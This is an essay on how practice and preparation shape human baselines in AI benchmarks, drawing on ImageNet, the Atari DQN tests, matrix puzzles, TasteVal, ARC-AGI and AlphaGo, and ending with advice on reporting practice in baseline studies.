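*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that untrained people found the challenge's task extremely hard. They most often missed the right category because they didn't know it existed. To measure human performance, the organisers therefore relied mainly on two people who had practised on labelled images. While working, these annotators could search the list of categories and see 13 example pictures for each.

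| | Annotator with 500 practice images | Annotator with 100 practice images |
|---|---|---|
| Scored images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's error rate | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Almost half of the errors by the annotator with less practice came from overlooking the correct category on the list. Without those errors, the annotator's error rate would have been about 6%, close to that of GoogLeNet, which won the contest in 2014. Knowing what is on the list is largely a matter of format familiarity, so these errors are weak evidence about how well the person recognised objects.

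Two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from differences in talent or patience, but practice is a plausible explanation because it makes people aware of categories they would otherwise overlook.

A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program with an error rate below the human rate of 5.1%, and presented it as the first to surpass people on this test. The paper also says the result doesn't mean machines recognise objects better than people in general. The human rate came from one person, whose 500 practice images would have taken a little over eight hours at the annotators' average pace of about one image a minute.

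Practice may also have taught the annotators ImageNet's labelling conventions. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the set the practice images came from. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images fitted more than one label. Someone who learns which of several fitting labels ImageNet tends to use will score better without getting better at recognising objects.

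Researchers can also change the task instead of training people. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes choosing among 1,000 categories as infeasible for untrained people, so its participants chose from a short list of likely labels for each picture. The study's aim was to get better labels, not a human baseline. In a baseline, the short list would remove most of the need for practice, but a fair comparison would require giving the model the same list.

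#### Two hours per game

In 2015 DeepMind tested its DQN system on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of non-stop play, roughly 450 times as long as the tester practised. DeepMind concluded that DQN had reached a level comparable to the tester's.

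Researchers went on to use the tester's results as a scale:

normalised score = (system's score − score from random play) / (tester's score − score from random play)

In the game Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the tester scored 30.5, so a system that scores 59.3 gets 200%.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) applied the same formula to human world records in 58 games. The median record was about 4,400%, while the median for Rainbow, a successor to DQN, was 200%. The paper calls the tester's scores a beginner baseline and argues that claims of superhuman performance based on them are misleading.

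World records are an extreme comparison too, because they are the best scores anyone has registered. Neither the record holders nor the tester represent a typical good player. Some of the gap may also come from playing time, since the tester had to stop after five minutes.

The tester's scores are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) takes them as fixed reference values for 26 games and labels them "professional-human". The label does not indicate that the professional had practised each game for only two hours.

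#### Matrix puzzles with and without experience

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues trained models on 1.2 million computer-generated matrix puzzles. Their best model then solved 62.6% of new puzzles of the same kind.

Barrett and colleagues also tried the puzzles informally on people. Those with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while those with none often failed to answer all the questions. They decided not to publish a human baseline because they thought it would be misleading, since people normally take these tests without experience, whereas the models had trained on a large set of examples.

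The paper doesn't give the number of people or the newcomers' scores, so the human results are too vague for a precise comparison. The experienced solvers may also have been good at such puzzles to begin with. Even so, the model clearly did worse than the experienced solvers and may well have done better than many of the newcomers.

### Experts who were paid to prepare

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prepared its human group more deliberately. The benchmark compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, and at least two worked on each problem.

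Before the test, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and to write a short literature review. The experts had only a high-level summary of the problem during this time, so they could catch up on the field but had little chance to work out a solution in advance.

Experts and models then worked under the same conditions. They described experiments to an AI coding agent, which ran them and reported the results. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours in total, whichever came first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

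The baseline was the best expert attempt at each problem, while the models' results were averages over six runs per problem. A best attempt is a more demanding baseline than an average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, about twice the usual gain from retaking an identical test. Every expert did the preparatory reading, so the study can't be used to measure how much it helped, but choosing the best attempt may have raised the baseline more than the reading did.

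### Testing cold

The main argument for testing people cold comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its existing knowledge and experience to learn new skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data.

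Suppose two people each solve 70% of a set of puzzles, one after five practice puzzles and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. If a researcher gives both people 5,000 practice puzzles before the test, this difference may disappear from their scores. Preparation therefore makes the test a worse measure of learning efficiency for people as well as for models. Barrett and colleagues similarly point out that human intelligence tests can become invalid when people prepare so much that they learn shortcuts specific to the test.

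Chollet also tried to limit the knowledge his tests require to what people probably have from birth, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The tests should avoid language, learned symbols such as arrows, and games such as chess, for which some people have trained. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this approach as comparing a system with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, based on how much data each needs rather than how well each can eventually do.

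Cold testing has a practical advantage as well. A team that doesn't have to train anyone can afford to test hundreds of people.

#### The model may not be cold

Testing people cold doesn't undo a model's training. By Chollet's own standard, a valid test must control for the experience of both people and models, and it shouldn't be used to compare systems that have more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles fails this condition. The ARC Prize Foundation can keep its test items private, but it can't inspect most developers' training data, so in *ARC-AGI-3* it promises to discount gains from training aimed at the benchmark only "to the extent possible".

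If people who have never seen a puzzle type beat a model that may have practised it, the model probably learns less efficiently than they do, unless the format put it at a disadvantage. A win for the model is harder to interpret, because practice the testers don't know about could explain it. Models' current high scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that they can play the games very well, but are weaker evidence that they learn as efficiently as people.

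#### A single encounter leaves out later learning

*Continual-ARC* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI measures learning within a single episode, but not whether a system retains the skill afterward or does better on similar tasks. It therefore gives systems a long stream of tasks built from ARC-AGI puzzles. Keeping notes and programs helped little or not at all with unseen tasks, while training a model on a teacher's moves helped considerably.

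People keep some benefit from practice for years, so testing them only on first contact with a task may miss an advantage that matters in most jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that a benchmark built around one type of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

### Training people first

People who claim that AI has surpassed humans at a task usually mean humans who can do the task. Nobody would call a chess program superhuman for beating adults who had learned the rules that morning. If a model has had extensive training, beating untrained people may show only that training helps.

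The Go match between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, is an example of a comparison with a trained person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, reports that AlphaGo learned from more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo's victory was strong evidence that it played better than a leading professional, but no evidence that it learned efficiently, since it had played at least 2,000 times as many games.

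#### Few people, and unusual ones

Training people takes time, so trained groups tend to be small. The Atari baseline had one person, ImageNet's had two, and TasteVal had an average of three experts per problem. For the ImageNet annotator with an error rate of 5.1%, the usual 95% interval is about 4.0% to 6.2%. That interval accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, not for differences between people, which can't be estimated from one annotator. The other annotator's error rate was about seven points higher.

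Trained groups also aren't random samples of the population. People willing to label hundreds of photographs for practice are probably more patient than most, and TasteVal's experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. The experts' results are a demanding standard for a model, but they don't show what people in general can do.

It is also unclear when to stop training. The Atari tester had two hours of practice per game, and the world records suggest that people can become far better than the tester did. A team could train a pilot group until its scores level off, but this might take weeks for a complicated game. It is often easier to recruit people whose jobs have already trained them. A radiologist doesn't need a course in reading X-rays, although a few practice cases would help with unfamiliar viewing software.

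### Giving both sides the same conditions

When researchers test people and models differently, that may explain some of the difference in their scores. Burnell and colleagues therefore propose testing both under the same conditions. They also propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so that the baseline is not limited to a few specialists or to whoever signs up online.

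Buckner argues that researchers often judge machines against an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". They examine a machine's training and errors in detail but seldom look as critically at how people perform. For example, critics call neural networks data-hungry because people can learn a new handwritten character after seeing it once. Buckner replies that human learning involves more examples than common sense suggests. An adult who sees a new character has been looking at letters and drawings for decades.

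Millière and Rathkopf respond to the objection that human thinking is the only proper standard for language models. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they don't think a model must solve a problem as people do to count as having an ability. They also want people and models to face similar auxiliary demands. The first study of nested clauses did not meet this condition.

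#### The same conditions can be easier for one side

Testing people and models under identical conditions doesn't guarantee that the test is equally familiar to both or equally demanding for both. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then reordered the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

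Webb and colleagues replied that the reordered alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly unless they could run code. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the alphabet and count along it. The same puzzle therefore probably placed a heavier auxiliary demand on the models than on people. Current models can often run code, so they may no longer have this problem.

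Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with several tasks in different formats, so that one awkward format can't dominate the result. This works best if some formats favour people and others favour models. If the models have had more exposure to every format than the people have, averaging across formats won't remove their advantage.

#### People can't match the amount of training

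It isn't feasible to give people as much practice as models get. At one puzzle a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need almost seven years to get through the 1.2 million matrix puzzles that Barrett and colleagues used for training.

A team can sometimes limit the model's practice instead. Atari 100K, a later benchmark with 26 of the Atari games, allows a system 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play, which is roughly the tester's practice time. This works well for a system that starts with no knowledge of games. It is much less informative for a large language model, which was already trained on text about many of these games. Fine-tuning all models on the same material, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the models more practice.

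A team can make the task equally clear to people and models by giving each the orientation needed to produce valid answers, even if people get a five-minute tutorial and models get a few examples in the prompt. It is hard to do this without also teaching the ability being tested.

### Which baseline supports which claim?

| Claim about the AI system | Human group | Preparation | What would undermine the claim |
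|---|---|---|---|
| It learns new tasks as efficiently as people | Ordinary adults at first contact | How to use the controls, and nothing about strategy | Signs that the system trained on similar tasks |
| It can replace a working professional | People who do the job | Their normal training and tools, plus practice with the test's interface | A test that leaves out important parts of the job |
| It has a particular ability | People who understand the task | Enough orientation for both sides to give valid answers | A large drop in its score when only the format changes |

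A learning curve is better evidence for a claim about learning efficiency than a single score. A team could test separate groups of people after zero, five and twenty practice items, and give the model the same numbers of examples. Starting level with people and improving faster would be better evidence of efficient learning than starting far ahead and barely improving, since in that case the model may have learned the task beforehand.

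A claim that a model can replace professionals needs to specify who would otherwise do the work. In METR's test on its own code, outside contractors and the people who maintained the code took very different amounts of time. The tasks also have to resemble the job. TasteVal is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can choose experiments at least as efficiently as well-prepared experts. But its researchers set the problems, left the programming to a separate agent and designed the tasks to give quick feedback, so the result doesn't show that the model could do a researcher's whole job.

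Human scores matter least when the claim is only that a system has some ability. A program that reliably recognises 1,000 kinds of object can do so whether or not people can. A human group is still useful here because it shows whether the items are solvable and the instructions are clear. For this purpose the group doesn't have to be representative.

Many teams want to make more than one of these claims, and they could do so by testing people cold, training them, and then testing them again on an alternate form. If ImageNet's organisers had done this with 20 people, they could have reported the error rates of newcomers and practised people, and how much both rates vary from person to person.

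### What should a report state about practice?

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, has detailed requirements for human baselines. They don't mention practice.

| Subject | Minimum requirement | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the team recruited them |
| Results | Summary of human scores | Uncertainty, the reason for the chosen summary, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
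| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the team motivated people, time spent on a typical question, and anything else that may have significantly affected performance |

A careful team could report practice as a difference between the two tests, or as another factor that affected performance, but a team that hadn't considered it could easily leave it out. The standard's example of a good report includes the experts' degrees, years of experience, pay and average time per question, but omits whether they had seen this kind of question before.

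A fuller report would include:

- what experience people had with the item type, answer format and interface, including from earlier studies, and how the team found out
- how many practice items they did, how long they spent on them, what feedback they got, and whether anyone taught them strategies
- whether the team shuffled the scored items, and how success changed from the first items to the last
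- how many people the team excluded after practice or a quiz, and how they scored if they took the test anyway
- whether the human figure is an average, the best attempt or a majority vote
- what is known about the model's training on similar tasks, which examples its prompt contained, and what its harness supplied

Researchers often won't know what training the model had, and they should say so in the report. Otherwise readers may assume that the model was as new to the task as the people were.

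For a baseline on grid puzzles, a team might write: "None of our 200 participants reported having seen such puzzles before. Each completed a five-minute tutorial on the editor and two practice puzzles, with no advice on strategy. We shuffled the order of the scored puzzles for each person. Participants solved 58% of the first five and 66% of the last five. We excluded nobody. The model's prompt contained the same two practice puzzles, with solutions. Its developer has not disclosed whether the model was trained on similar puzzles."
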